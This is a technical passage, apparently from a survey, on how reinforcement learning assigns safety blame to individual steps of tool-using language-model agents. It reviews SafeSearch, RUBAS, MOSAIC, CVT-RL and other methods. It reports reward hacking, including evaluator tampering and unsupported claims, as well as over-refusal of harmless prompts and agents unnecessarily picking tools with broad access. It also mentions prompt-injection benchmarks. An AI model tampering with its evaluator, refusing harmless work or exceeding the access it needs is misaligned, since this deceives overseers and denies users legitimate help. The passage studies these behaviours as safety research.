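Adding a step score to GRPO doesn't require a new objective. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) writes GRPO's objective with a separate advantage $A_{i,t}$ for each token, and ordinary GRPO is the special case in which every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A developer can use any per-turn number as the advantage for the tokens in that turn.

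In *MT-GRPO*, a version of GRPO for several turns, the training program compares each turn's reward with the rewards that other runs earned at the same turn. The method comes from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), and *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives the advantage for turn $k$ of a $K$-turn run as

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_i$$

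where $A^I_{i,l}$ is the normalised reward of turn $l$ and $A^O_i$ the normalised outcome. Suppose one of ten database runs does harm and a guard flags only its migration. Both the guard's verdict at turn 4 and the harm label then give a normalised blame of $(1 - 0.1)/0.3 = 3$. Turns 1 to 4 get 6 each and turn 5 gets 3. The final report escapes the guard's penalty, but listing the files gets as much blame as the migration, because the sum includes every later turn. For local blame, the developer would have to shrink the later terms, as GAE does, or drop them.

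*ToolVerse* (2026) splits each turn's advantage into a local part, for whether the call was right, and a future part, for what followed. Rules check each call, and an agent gets credit for later turns only if the current one was valid. This works for rigid tool tasks, where an early mistake often ruins everything after it, but less well for judging harm, because an agent can make a careless connection and still deserve credit for stopping.

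Comparing runs at the same turn can give the wrong baseline when the runs are in different states. At turn 4, some of the database runs face production and most don't, so the average verdict is 0.1, although the correct baseline for runs facing production is 0.6. The migration therefore gets a blame of 0.9 where the true advantage is 0.4, and stopping gets a credit of only 0.1 where it should get 0.6. MT-GRPO avoids this mismatch by sampling several continuations from each state, but the number of runs then grows exponentially with the number of turns, which *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* calls computationally prohibitive for long tasks. With eight continuations at each branching point, four successive branchings give 4,096 runs.

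Changes in danger don't need the tree, because if the predictions are correct, the expected change is zero at every turn, whatever state the agent is in. Subtracting the same-turn average then barely changes the scores, and the migration keeps its score of 0.4. Dividing by the same-turn standard deviation is riskier. The true changes at turns 1 and 2 are zero, so the division would enlarge the scorer's noise until it had the same spread as the real differences at turn 4. Using one standard deviation for all turns avoids this.

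The published evidence for per-turn advantages is about task success. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) treats each turn as an action with its own reward and reports clear gains over GRPO with one reward per episode, using the same data and infrastructure. In Gu and colleagues' guard training, however, step rewards normalised over unrelated steps did worse than a single episode reward.

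### The price of harm

So far the cost has stood alone, but the agent also has a task to finish. The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract the cost advantage with a weight. Papers usually write the weight as $\lambda$; here it is $\nu$, to keep it apart from the parameter in GAE:

$$\hat A_{\text{mix}} = \hat A_r - \nu\,\hat A_c$$

Suppose the agent in front of production earns a task reward of 1 for running the migration and 0 for stopping to check. It runs the migration with probability 0.6, so the reward advantages are 0.4 and $-0.6$, the same as the cost advantages. The mixed advantage of the migration is therefore $(1-\nu) \times 0.4$. With a fixed weight of $\nu = 0.8$, this is positive, so training pushes the agent towards always running the migration, which raises the rate of harm from 10% to about 17% of episodes. With a fixed weight of 1.2, training pushes the rate of harm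 towards zero. A developer who doesn't know the break-even weight has to find it by trial and error, and it changes whenever the task reward does.

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight during training. The developer sets a budget $d$ for the expected cost $J_C$, and the training program maximises the task reward $J_R$ within it:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \ \text{ subject to } \ J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad \nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

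With a budget of 0.02, a step size $\alpha$ of 1 and a measured harm rate of 0.10, a multiplier of 0.8 rises by $0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$ to 0.88. If the rate stays at 0.10 for two more updates, the multiplier reaches 1.04. At that value, the mixed advantage of the migration has fallen from $0.08$ to $-0.016$ and that of stopping has risen from $-0.12$ to $0.024$, so the policy starts to stop more often. Once the harm rate falls to 0.01, the multiplier drops by 0.01 per update.

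A budget also permits some harm. Here, a budget of 0.02 lets the agent run the unchecked migration on production 12% of the time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls the multiplier the shadow price of a budget, meaning the task reward gained by raising the budget slightly, and keeps such budgets separate from hard rules about which actions are admissible at each step. For irreversible damage, a hard rule that blocks the call is safer.

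Even with step scores, the multiplier's update needs episodes labelled for harm. The changes in danger average zero over episodes when the predictions are correct, so a multiplier updated by comparing their sum with the budget would never rise. The labels give a noisy estimate of the harm rate when harm is rare. With a budget of one harmful episode in 1,000 and 256 episodes per batch, most batches from an agent exactly on budget contain no harm, and the multiplier falls. A batch with one harmful episode has a rate of 0.0039, nearly four times the budget, and the multiplier rises. A small step size averages out these jumps but makes the multiplier slow to react. At $\alpha = 1$ and a true rate ten times the budget, the multiplier needs about 110 updates to go from 0 to 1.

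### Multipliers in practice

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PPO-LTL, which applies this mixed advantage to a simulated car and a simulated robot rather than to language models. A developer writes rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "always avoid collisions". A monitor follows each episode and assigns a cost to any step where the agent breaks a rule. PPO-LTL computes separate GAE estimates for the reward and each rule's cost, and each rule has its own multiplier. A similar monitor could use a coding agent's log of tool calls to enforce "no migration before a backup", without a learned scorer.

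In the driving simulator CARLA, PPO-LTL with a strict cost limit had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO and 0.233 for PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian cost. Each figure averages three training runs with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the gap to plain PPO is only about 1.3 standard errors. None of the cars drove well. PPO-LTL with a looser limit got furthest in that comparison, but completed only 24% of its routes. In the robot environment, PPO-LTL hit walls in 4.3% to 4.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO.

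The final multipliers were close to zero, so it is hard to credit them for the improvement. In CARLA, the strict version finished with an average cost of 0.25, well above its limit of 0.02, and a multiplier of 0.03. At that weight, the cost advantage hardly affects the update. Zhang and colleagues prove that training settles near a stationary point, but their bound contains error terms that more training doesn't remove, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy meets its cost limit.

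InteractCS-RL applies a multiplier to language-model agents. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, train a customer-service agent for food delivery against simulated customers. Cost here is a business expense, mainly compensation that the agent offers, and has nothing to do with safety. The advantage of turn $t$ in dialogue $i$ is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \text{Norm}\big(R^O_i + R^P_{i,t} - \nu\,\mathbb{1}[d_{i,t}]\big)$$

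where $R^O_i$ is the customer's final satisfaction, $R^P_{i,t}$ a language model's rating of the turn against service principles (0, 0.5 or 1 for each), and $\mathbb{1}[d_{i,t}]$ is 1 if the agent made a costly decision in that turn. The normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation over all turns. Only the turn that offers compensation pays for it, so the cost signal stays local under GRPO. A guard's verdict could take the place of the indicator.

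To keep the multiplier from overshooting, Gao and colleagues replace the simple update with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

$$u_k = K_P\,e_k + K_I\,E_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1}), \qquad \nu_{k+1} = \min\big(\nu_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \nu_k + u_k)\big)$$

Here $e_k = J_{C,k} - d$ is the current overspend, $E_k$ is the sum of all overspends so far, and $u_k$ is the change in the multiplier, which stays between 0 and a fixed maximum. Suppose the harm rate is 0.10 for three updates and then 0.01, again with a budget of 0.02, and the gains are arbitrarily set to $K_P = 1$ and $K_I = K_D = 0.1$. At the fourth update, the simple rule lowers the multiplier by 0.01, while the controller raises it by 0.004 because $E_k$ is still 0.23. The last term is negative because the cost has just fallen sharply, so a large enough $K_D$ would lower the multiplier.

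Gao and colleagues report that the agent resolved more requests at lower cost than supervised fine-tuning, GRPO-type baselines and closed commercial models, and that the gains carried over to τ²-bench, a public test of tool-using service agents. This result provides little evidence about rare harm, because compensation is common and a program can count it. If a company's budget allows compensation in 20% of dialogues, a batch of 256 dialogues measures the rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, an eighth of the budget. With a harm budget of one in 1,000 dialogues, the standard error for the same batch size is twice the budget.

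CVT-RL (Meng, 2026, *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*) comes closest to safety training for tool-using agents. It combines multipliers with a credit for single steps. It picks up to eight steps per episode and changes each in four ways: deleting it, paraphrasing it, substituting other evidence or altering the tool's output. A frozen copy of the policy then completes the episode from each version. The credit is the difference in the probability of task success, so it measures usefulness. Harm enters through separate costs, including one for unsafe tool calls with a budget of 0.06.

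The multiplier changes slowly. With a step size of 0.05, an unsafe-call cost of 0.10, which is 0.04 over the limit, raises it by only 0.002 per update, so it would take 500 of the 3,000 updates to reach 1. An extra quadratic penalty immediately adds $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$ to the effective weight at the same cost, as much as the multiplier gains in 40 updates.

Averaged over four groups of tasks, CVT-RL succeeded on 78.9% of tasks, compared with 75.4% for a baseline that learned an ordinary process reward from the same replays. Reward hacking, which here includes tampering with the evaluator and claiming unsupported results, was 3.9% for CVT-RL and 7.2% for the baseline. Without the constraints, CVT-RL's hacking rate was 12.9% and its success rate was 77.1%. Human reviewers blind to the method found hacking rates of 4.6% for CVT-RL and 8.1% for the baseline. The results give a single hacking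 rate, so they don't show how often the agents made unsafe calls or whether they kept to that budget. The reported compute is also puzzling, because four replays for each of four kinds of change at eight steps make 128 per episode, yet Meng reports generation compute 3.9 times that of supervised fine-tuning.

A revised version of the paper describes a flaw in the original credit, which compared the agent's action with an alternative that depended on that action. A paraphrase of "run the migration" still runs the migration, so the difference is near zero however bad the action was. The revised version corrects this by comparing each action with one drawn from a distribution that depends only on the history. In an ablation on the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue, returning to the action-dependent comparison lowered performance by 1.5 points, and adding the credit to both the reward and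 the advantage, as the original version did, lowered it by about one point. Both differences are close to the spread between training runs.

The revised version also tests credit and constraints separately on MuSiQue, averaged over eight training runs.

| Step credit | Cost constraints | Answer and evidence both correct | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 30.14% | 17.30% |
| yes | no | 36.15% | 14.05% |
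| no | yes | 31.03% | 9.59% |
| yes | yes | 36.82% | 6.28% |

The step credit accounts for nearly all of the gain in correct answers, and the constraints account for most of the fall in unsupported claims. However, the credit in this experiment measured task success, whereas a step score for harm would have to improve the cost advantage itself. Unsupported claims are also far more common than the harm such a score would have to prevent, making up 17% of all claims when the agent trained with neither method.

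## What training on step-level safety rewards has achieved

CVT-RL credited individual steps for task success and handled harm through separate costs. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) included a step-level harm score in the reward, and also trained the same agent without that score. The agent's only tool is a search engine. It can write up to three queries and receives three Wikipedia passages for each before answering the user.

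Access to search makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, even when the user's request stays the same. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% without tools, to 27.3% as a search agent, and to 36.3% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, a user asks how to track someone's location without consent. The model without tools refuses, while the agent may look up court cases and condense them into something usable.

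### A reward on each search query

The training data mix 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 harmful requests from WildTeaming, a collection of prompts that disguise such requests, for example as role play. A correct answer to a factual question receives a reward of 1. The language model GPT-OSS-20B judges answers to harmful requests. An unsafe answer receives −1.5, and a safe one receives its helpfulness score, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer.

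The same model also labels every query that the agent writes for a harmful request. The reward for query number $t$ is

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{\,t-1} \times v_t, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the query is safe} \\ -3.5 & \text{if it is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

and it sits on the query's closing token. The judge sees only the text of the query, without the user's request or the passages that the agent has already read. It therefore has less context than the guard models that read the whole history.

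The query reward is very small. Writing an unsafe first query instead of a safe one lowers the agent's reward by 0.045, while giving an unsafe answer instead of a bare refusal lowers it by 2.5. The penalty for an unsafe query is also larger than the reward for a safe one, so a query's expected reward is positive only if its chance of being safe exceeds $3.5/4.5$, or 78%. When a request is likely to lead to an unsafe query, the agent does better not to search.

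Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model with PPO on several versions of this reward. They tested it on 919 prompts from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), on StrongREJECT, and on 500 held-out WildTeaming prompts. To see whether the agent still answered factual questions, they used TriviaQA, HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several pages, and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that Google fails to answer. The first three result columns in the table are for RRB, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, and the last lists results for TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle, in that order.

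| Reward during training | Harmful answers (%) | Episodes with a search (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 72.8 / 68.6 / 62.5 | 2.55 / 2.24 / 2.88 | 54.9 / 38.3 / 38.7 |
| SafeSearch (full reward) | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 21.8 / 4.9 / 8.5 | 2.69 / 2.65 / 2.16 | 54.9 / 39.8 / 40.8 |
| No query reward | 8.9 / 5.8 / 3.6 | 41.9 / 27.9 / 31.5 | 2.42 / 2.36 / 2.25 | 54.7 / 37.7 / 37.3 |
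| No helpfulness score | 2.6 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 31.9 / 19.9 / 12.5 | 1.81 / 1.70 / 1.45 | 54.5 / 38.5 / 37.6 |
| Neither | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 15.3 / 1.4 / 1.9 | 1.84 / 1.61 / 1.38 | 54.6 / 37.0 / 32.3 |

Most of the drop in harmful answers comes from the reward on the final answer. Without the query reward, the harmful rate on RRB still falls from 32.4% to 8.9%. Adding the query reward lowers it further to 2.2%, which cuts the number of harmful answers from about 82 to about 20. The agent also searches about half as often on RRB and less than a fifth as often on StrongREJECT, so part of the gain probably comes from not searching at all when a request looks dangerous. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changes, and the largest difference, on Bamboogle, is about eleven questions.

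### When the query reward made the agent search more

The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. Without the helpfulness score, every safe answer earns 4, whether it is a bare refusal or a careful explanation, and an agent trained on that reward alone learns to refuse without searching. Adding the query reward, a small bonus for each safe search, makes the agent search more on all three sets. The number of harmful answers rises from about one to five on StrongREJECT and from one or two to nine or ten on WildTeaming. On RRB, the share of harmful answers falls slightly, from 3.0% to 2.6%.

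Zhan and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff in which safe searching makes answers richer but somewhat more harmful. The helpfulness scores support this only weakly, rising by less than 0.1 on StrongREJECT and WildTeaming and falling slightly on RRB.

Rewarding each safe step encourages the agent to take more steps. Here the steps were searches, and every search brings in text that can lead to a harmful answer. A developer could avoid this by giving safe queries a reward of zero, so that the score could only discourage searching, but Zhan and colleagues don't report such a version.

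The published spread between runs is weak evidence of how reliable these differences are. Zhan and colleagues also report standard deviations over three runs for untrained models, so the runs were probably repeated tests, and each reward may have had only one training run. An experiment that varied the weight of the query reward provides some independent support for the differences. Averaged over the three harmful sets, every weight above zero gave less harm and more helpful safe answers than a weight of zero.

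Using the same kind of judgement as a filter, with no safety training, had little effect. Skipping the search whenever a query was unsafe left the harmful rates at 30.5%, 31.1% and 84.7%, only slightly below those of the unfiltered agent. Removing unsafe documents from the search results reduced them even less. The model could often still write the harmful answer from its own knowledge, so an unsafe query may be more a sign that the agent is going to comply than the cause of the harm.

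### The same judge gives the reward and the grade

Zhan and colleagues state in their appendix that GPT-OSS-20B supplied both the training reward and the harmful rates above. On 192 answers they labelled by hand, it agreed with the human safety label 89.1% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. They then regraded the main agents with Claude.

| Agent | Harmful answers, GPT-OSS-20B as grader (%) | Harmful answers, Claude Sonnet 4 as grader (%) |
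|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct answers only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 34.5 / 40.6 / 91.5 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 7.2 / 5.9 / 15.7 |

With Claude as the grader, SafeSearch removes about 80% to 85% of harmful answers, compared with the more than 90% reported in the paper's summary. Switching to Claude raises the ordinary agent's harmful rates by 2 to 4 points and those of the SafeSearch agent, which was trained on GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts, by 5 to 14 points. SafeSearch also loses its advantage in helpfulness. Its safe answers score 2.27 on RRB, and the ordinary agent's score 2.38.

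Claude did not grade the versions without the query reward. When GPT-OSS-20B graded the outputs, removing that reward raised the harmful rate by 6.7, 5.6 and 1.7 points on the three sets. Changing the grader shifted SafeSearch's harmful rates by 5.0, 5.7 and 13.8 points, so the benefit of the query reward could be smaller or larger under an independent grader.

The training also made the agent more cautious with harmless requests. On 300 OR-Bench prompts that look dangerous but are not, the untrained agent refused 5.4%, the agent trained on correct answers refused 1.0%, and the SafeSearch agent refused 12.1%. When SafeSearch was trained without the helpfulness score, the agent refused 27.3%.

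Credit assignment is easy in these episodes because each has at most four model outputs, the harm always lies in the last one, and the danger is usually clear from the user's first message. Nothing the agent does through its tool is irreversible. In the database example, by contrast, the request is harmless and the danger appears only halfway through.

### One safety score for a whole episode

Projects that train agents that can send messages, edit files or move money have mostly used a single safety score per episode. They also measure harm, and on a wider range of tools than SafeSearch does.

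*RUBAS* gives each training task its own checklist. A program checks, for example, whether the agent called a forbidden tool, put a password into an argument or used its tools in the wrong order. Only the check for a refusal needs a model. The training program then combines the results for tool use, arguments, the final response and helpfulness into one weighted score per episode, although much of the information concerns single tool calls.

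The training set contains 2,353 synthetic tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful. The main result is the average risk across four benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench (general unsafe behaviour), InjecAgent (instructions planted in tool results), AgentHarm (malicious requests) and Agent Security Bench (here, attacks placed in the prompt). BFCL measures how much the safety training reduces ordinary tool-use ability.

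| Model | Measure | Untrained | Fixed rules as reward | Guard verdict as reward | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Average risk (%) | 52.7 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | BFCL (%) | 83.7 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Average risk (%) | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | BFCL (%) | 85.3 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Average risk (%) | 37.1 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 28.2 |
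| GLM-4.7-Flash | BFCL (%) | 68.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 |

The guard column reports a rare test of a guard model as a training reward. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, gave each finished episode +1 or −1. This worked nearly as well as fixed rules on the two Qwen models. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with either reward produced a model that could no longer call tools, and two further runs with each reward ended the same way. The low risk figures for GLM-4.7-Flash are therefore not evidence of safer behavior, since an agent that can't call tools can do little harm.

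All the rewards in the table cover whole episodes, so the table shows the value of a more detailed score but not how to assign credit within an episode. An ablation comes slightly closer to showing that. Removing the checks on the final response lowered the safety score (100 minus the average risk) by 12.0 points, and removing the checks on tool use lowered it by 5.7. Information about individual calls therefore helped even though no call received its own credit. Removing the argument checks raised safety by 6.2 points but made ordinary tool calling worse by 3.8.

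In one of the paper's case studies, which resembles the database accident, a user asked agents to clear unnecessary files. Most of the agents trained with other methods deleted files straight away, while the agent trained on the checklist asked for confirmation first.

The fixed rules in that comparison come from *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which sorts requests into three kinds. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask for confirmation before a sensitive action such as deleting a folder. A simulated user answers "yes" or "no" at random, and the agent earns the reward only if it asks and then follows the answer. The paper describes a reward for each step, but this rule depends on both the question and what follows it, so the reward probably covers the whole exchange.

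After training against malicious users and malicious tools, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Sha and colleagues' own test of malicious prompts rose from 0.9 to 99.9, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 5.6 to 99.2. On public benchmarks, attack success against the larger model fell from 12.4 to 3.0 on InjecAgent, but the model's BFCL score also dropped from 95.5 to 67.3, and its score on the live version of BFCL dropped from 74.8 to 42.2. Sha and colleagues claim strong utility on benign tasks, which holds on their own utility test but not on BFCL or its live version.

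Safety did not carry over from one part of an episode to another. Training the 14-billion-parameter model only against malicious users made it far easier to attack through its tools, raising its InjecAgent score from 12.4 to 51.4.

### Comparing episodes in pairs

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* presents MOSAIC, a method that trains agents with rewards from a language model that judges episodes in pairs. The training program samples four episodes for each task, the judge picks the safer and more appropriate one from each of the six pairs, and an episode's reward is its number of wins, with half a point for a tie. The paper argues that a judge that scores episodes one at a time may give similar scores to an agent that refuses at once and one that follows a planted instruction for several turns before it stops. The difference is easier to see when the judge compares the two episodes directly.

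The agent also learns to write an explicit safety check before risky actions and can call a refusal tool that ends the episode. With Qwen2.5-7B, the pairwise reward did better than having the judge score each episode separately.

| Measure for Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Refusal of harmful tasks | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
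| Success of attacks in the user's prompt | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Success of attacks in tool results | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The effect of the training depended on the model. Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless AgentHarm tasks. Afterwards it refused only 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and attacks in tool results succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking changed little on harmful tasks but completed 85% of benign ones on Agent Security Bench, up from 44%.

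Pairwise judging improves the ranking of episodes, but every turn in an episode still gets the same credit. Suppose that in one run of the database task the agent asks the developer which database to use before connecting, and in another it connects to production by default and then stops. If the judge prefers the first run, as it should, GRPO discourages every turn of the second relative to the first, including the decision to stop.

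### Safety from examples instead of rewards

*Beyond Task Completion* defines a reward that multiplies a task-completion score by the verdict of its hazard detector, which is 0 for an unsafe episode and 1 otherwise. Training on this reward would have been a useful test, but the paper never uses it in reinforcement learning. It uses the detector only to select good episodes for the model to imitate in supervised training. The reinforcement learning that follows uses ordinary tasks and rewards only success.

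The examples comprise 2,199 successful ordinary episodes, 460 in which the agent noticed a hazard such as a fake website and finished the task safely, and 81 refusals. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, which operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They measured success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and the share of attacks avoided on OS-BLIND, where harmless instructions lead the agent into dangerous situations.

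| Training stage | Tasks completed, OSWorld (%) | Attacks avoided, OS-BLIND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.80 | 5.00 |
| After supervised training on all examples | 49.72 | 66.30 |
| After reinforcement learning on task success | 54.17 | 64.30 |

Nearly all of the safety gain depended on the 81 refusals. Without them, the supervised model avoided only 13.0% of attacks. The benchmark also counts an attack as avoided when the agent refuses or fails at the task, so 66.3% overstates how often the agent completed the task safely. Safety fell slightly in the last stage, which was one round of training with a small learning rate. That stage rewarded only task success, so it doesn't show what a safety reward, at any level, would have done.

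### Tools with more access than the task needs

In most of the tests so far, the danger comes from a malicious request or a planted instruction. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies cases closer to the database accident, where a well-meaning user asks for an ordinary task and the agent chooses a tool with more access than it needs, such as one that opens a whole workspace to answer a question about a calendar.

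The benchmark has 544 scenarios, each with three limited-access tools and three broad-access tools, any one of which can do the job. The limited tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool unnecessarily in 64.9% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after failures. It used a broad tool without trying a limited one in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

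Ordinary safety training did little to reduce agents' unnecessary use of broad tools. After training with a published method for teaching agents to refuse harmful tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's harm score also fell sharply, but its unnecessary use of broad tools declined only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

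Yang and colleagues trained models directly to prefer limited tools. They first fine-tuned the models on example episodes written by a much larger model, then applied GRPO with a rule-based reward for the whole episode. The reward is highest when the agent completes the task with limited tools. It tolerates use of a broad tool after the agent has properly tried the limited ones, and penalizes it most when the agent hasn't tried any. Unnecessary use of broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B. After the same training, the rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for its reasoning version. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection mostly stayed within a few points of their starting values.

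Yang and colleagues report only the combined effect of fine-tuning and GRPO, so the reward's separate contribution is unknown. This rule would be easy to turn into a step reward, because a program can check at each call, without a learned scorer, whether the agent is using a broad tool while an untried limited one remains. The penalty could then apply to that call, while earlier attempts with limited tools would keep their credit.

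### Testing where the credit goes

Only SafeSearch includes a comparison in which a step score for harm is the one thing that changes.

| Comparison | What differs between the agents | Does it isolate a step reward for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch with and without the query reward (7B, PPO) | The query reward | Yes, but not its placement |
| SafeSearch and training on correct answers | Harmful prompts in training and all safety rewards | No |
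| *RUBAS* and simpler rewards | How detailed the episode's score is | No |
| Pairwise and separate scores in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* | How the judge rates whole episodes | No |
| Sha and colleagues' trained and untrained agents | All of the safety training | No |
| Stages of *Beyond Task Completion* | Supervised examples, then a success reward | No, the reward never covers harm |
| Yang and colleagues' trained and untrained agents | Fine-tuning and an episode reward together | No |

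Even the first comparison changes two things at once, because removing the query reward removes both the judge's information about the queries and the credit given at the end of each query. To separate the two, a developer would need a third agent that receives the same query scores added to its final-answer reward. The gap between this third agent and one without query scores would measure the value of the information, and the gap between the third agent and SafeSearch would measure the value of the placement.

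Zhan and colleagues came close to testing this third agent when they also trained the 7B model with GRPO, which adds the query scores into the episode's total. Its harmful rates on the three sets were 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.6%, about as low as with PPO and lower on two of the three. The GRPO run also gave the safety reward a fifth of the weight it had in the PPO run and held the model closer to its starting point, and there was no GRPO run without the query reward. But if placing the penalty on the query itself were essential, the GRPO agent should have done clearly worse.

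Where the safety reward is placed should matter more in long episodes, where equal blame spreads over many harmless turns, and when harm is rare. Testing this would take a lot of labeled data. In SafeSearch, a few hundred prompts are enough to see a difference because the harmful requests trigger harm so often. If one agent caused harm in two of every 1,000 ordinary episodes and another in one, a developer would need about 23,500 episodes from each agent, each with a reliable harm label, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

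## Sources of error in bootstrapped harm estimates

Step scores should help most in long episodes, but a cost value head that learns from its own predictions is also most likely to be wrong in those episodes. Several faults can cause these errors, and each produces different symptoms. The calculations below assume a 50-turn episode with one harm label at the end and no discount.

### Little of the target is real

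Written out in full, the lambda-return target for turn $t$ is

$$y_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,\hat V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{T-t}\,h$$

Only the last term contains observed data. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) derives the same weight, $\lambda^{T-t}$, for long mathematical answers, where the correctness of the answer replaces the harm label.

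| Turns in the episode | Label's weight at turn 1, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Label's weight at turn 1, $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 83% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 14% |

At $\lambda = 0.95$ and 50 turns, the episode's outcome makes up 8% of the first turn's target, and the head's later predictions make up the other 92%. If the head predicts 0.1 throughout, the target for turn 1 is 0.17 after a harmful episode and 0.09 after a harmless one. If it predicts 0 throughout and the true risk is 0.1, the targets for turn 1 average only 0.008.

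When a reward arrives only at the end of an episode, predictions for the middle steps are poorly constrained, and TD updates carry their errors backwards. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why PPO becomes unstable on multi-turn tasks. The paper's tasks reward success, but a single harm label at the end of an episode is just as sparse.

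### The label spreads slowly

One-step TD, the case $\lambda = 0$, uses the label only at the last turn. In a 50-turn episode, a head that always predicts 0.3 therefore has a TD residual of zero at the first 49 turns, whatever the real rate of harm. *RUDDER* (2018) makes the general point that a delayed reward leaves TD estimates biased for a long time.

Even with exact fitting, the label moves back only one turn per pass over the data, and real training moves each prediction only part of the way toward its target. If each pass closes 10% of the gap, the prediction for turn 1 has received less than 0.1% of the correction after 300 passes and takes about 500 to get halfway to the right value. A higher $\lambda$ speeds this up a lot. At $\lambda = 0.95$ with exact fitting, the starting guess makes up 45% of the first turn's value after three passes and 3.5% after six.

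Ascari and colleagues prove a matching limit for their safety critic in the grid world. If a manoeuvre lasts at most $N$ steps, repeated updates reach the correct probability of safety within $N$ rounds from any starting guess. The proof assumes exact averages over everything that could happen next, which an agent working in text never has.

A head that starts near zero underestimates risk in early turns until the label's effect spreads back to them. A developer can reduce this error by initializing the head to predict the average harm rate. Predictions for early turns are then about right on average, and only the differences between situations still have to spread back.

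### One wrong prediction reaches earlier turns

Suppose an episode is harmless and the true risk is zero throughout. At turn 19, a tool result lists a test file with "production" in its name, and the head predicts a risk of 0.5 before turn 20. Its other predictions are correct.

| Target | One-step TD | $\lambda = 0.95$ | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 19, first pass | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Turn 10, first pass | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
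| Turn 1, first pass | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Turn 1, after many passes, if the error at turn 20 persists | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 |

Under one-step TD, the whole error moves back one turn per pass. Even if the head then learns the right value at turn 20, the false 0.5 still passes through all the earlier turns before it disappears. If the head doesn't learn the right value, turns 1 to 19 all end up at 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the error reaches every earlier turn at once, but at a twentieth of its size.

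That protection is weaker when the error lasts. The misleading file name stays in the history, so the head may be wrong for several turns in a row. If it predicts 0.5 from turn 20 to turn 30, the estimates for earlier turns settle at 0.22 even with $\lambda = 0.95$.

The error also affects the policy update. Schulman and colleagues note that subtracting the value as a baseline adds no bias, so the false 0.5 causes no systematic error at turn 20, where it shifts the score of every possible action equally. At turn 19, however, it increases the harm attributed to listing the test files, the action that led to turn 20. One-step TD adds 0.5 to that harm, and $\lambda = 0.95$ adds 0.025.

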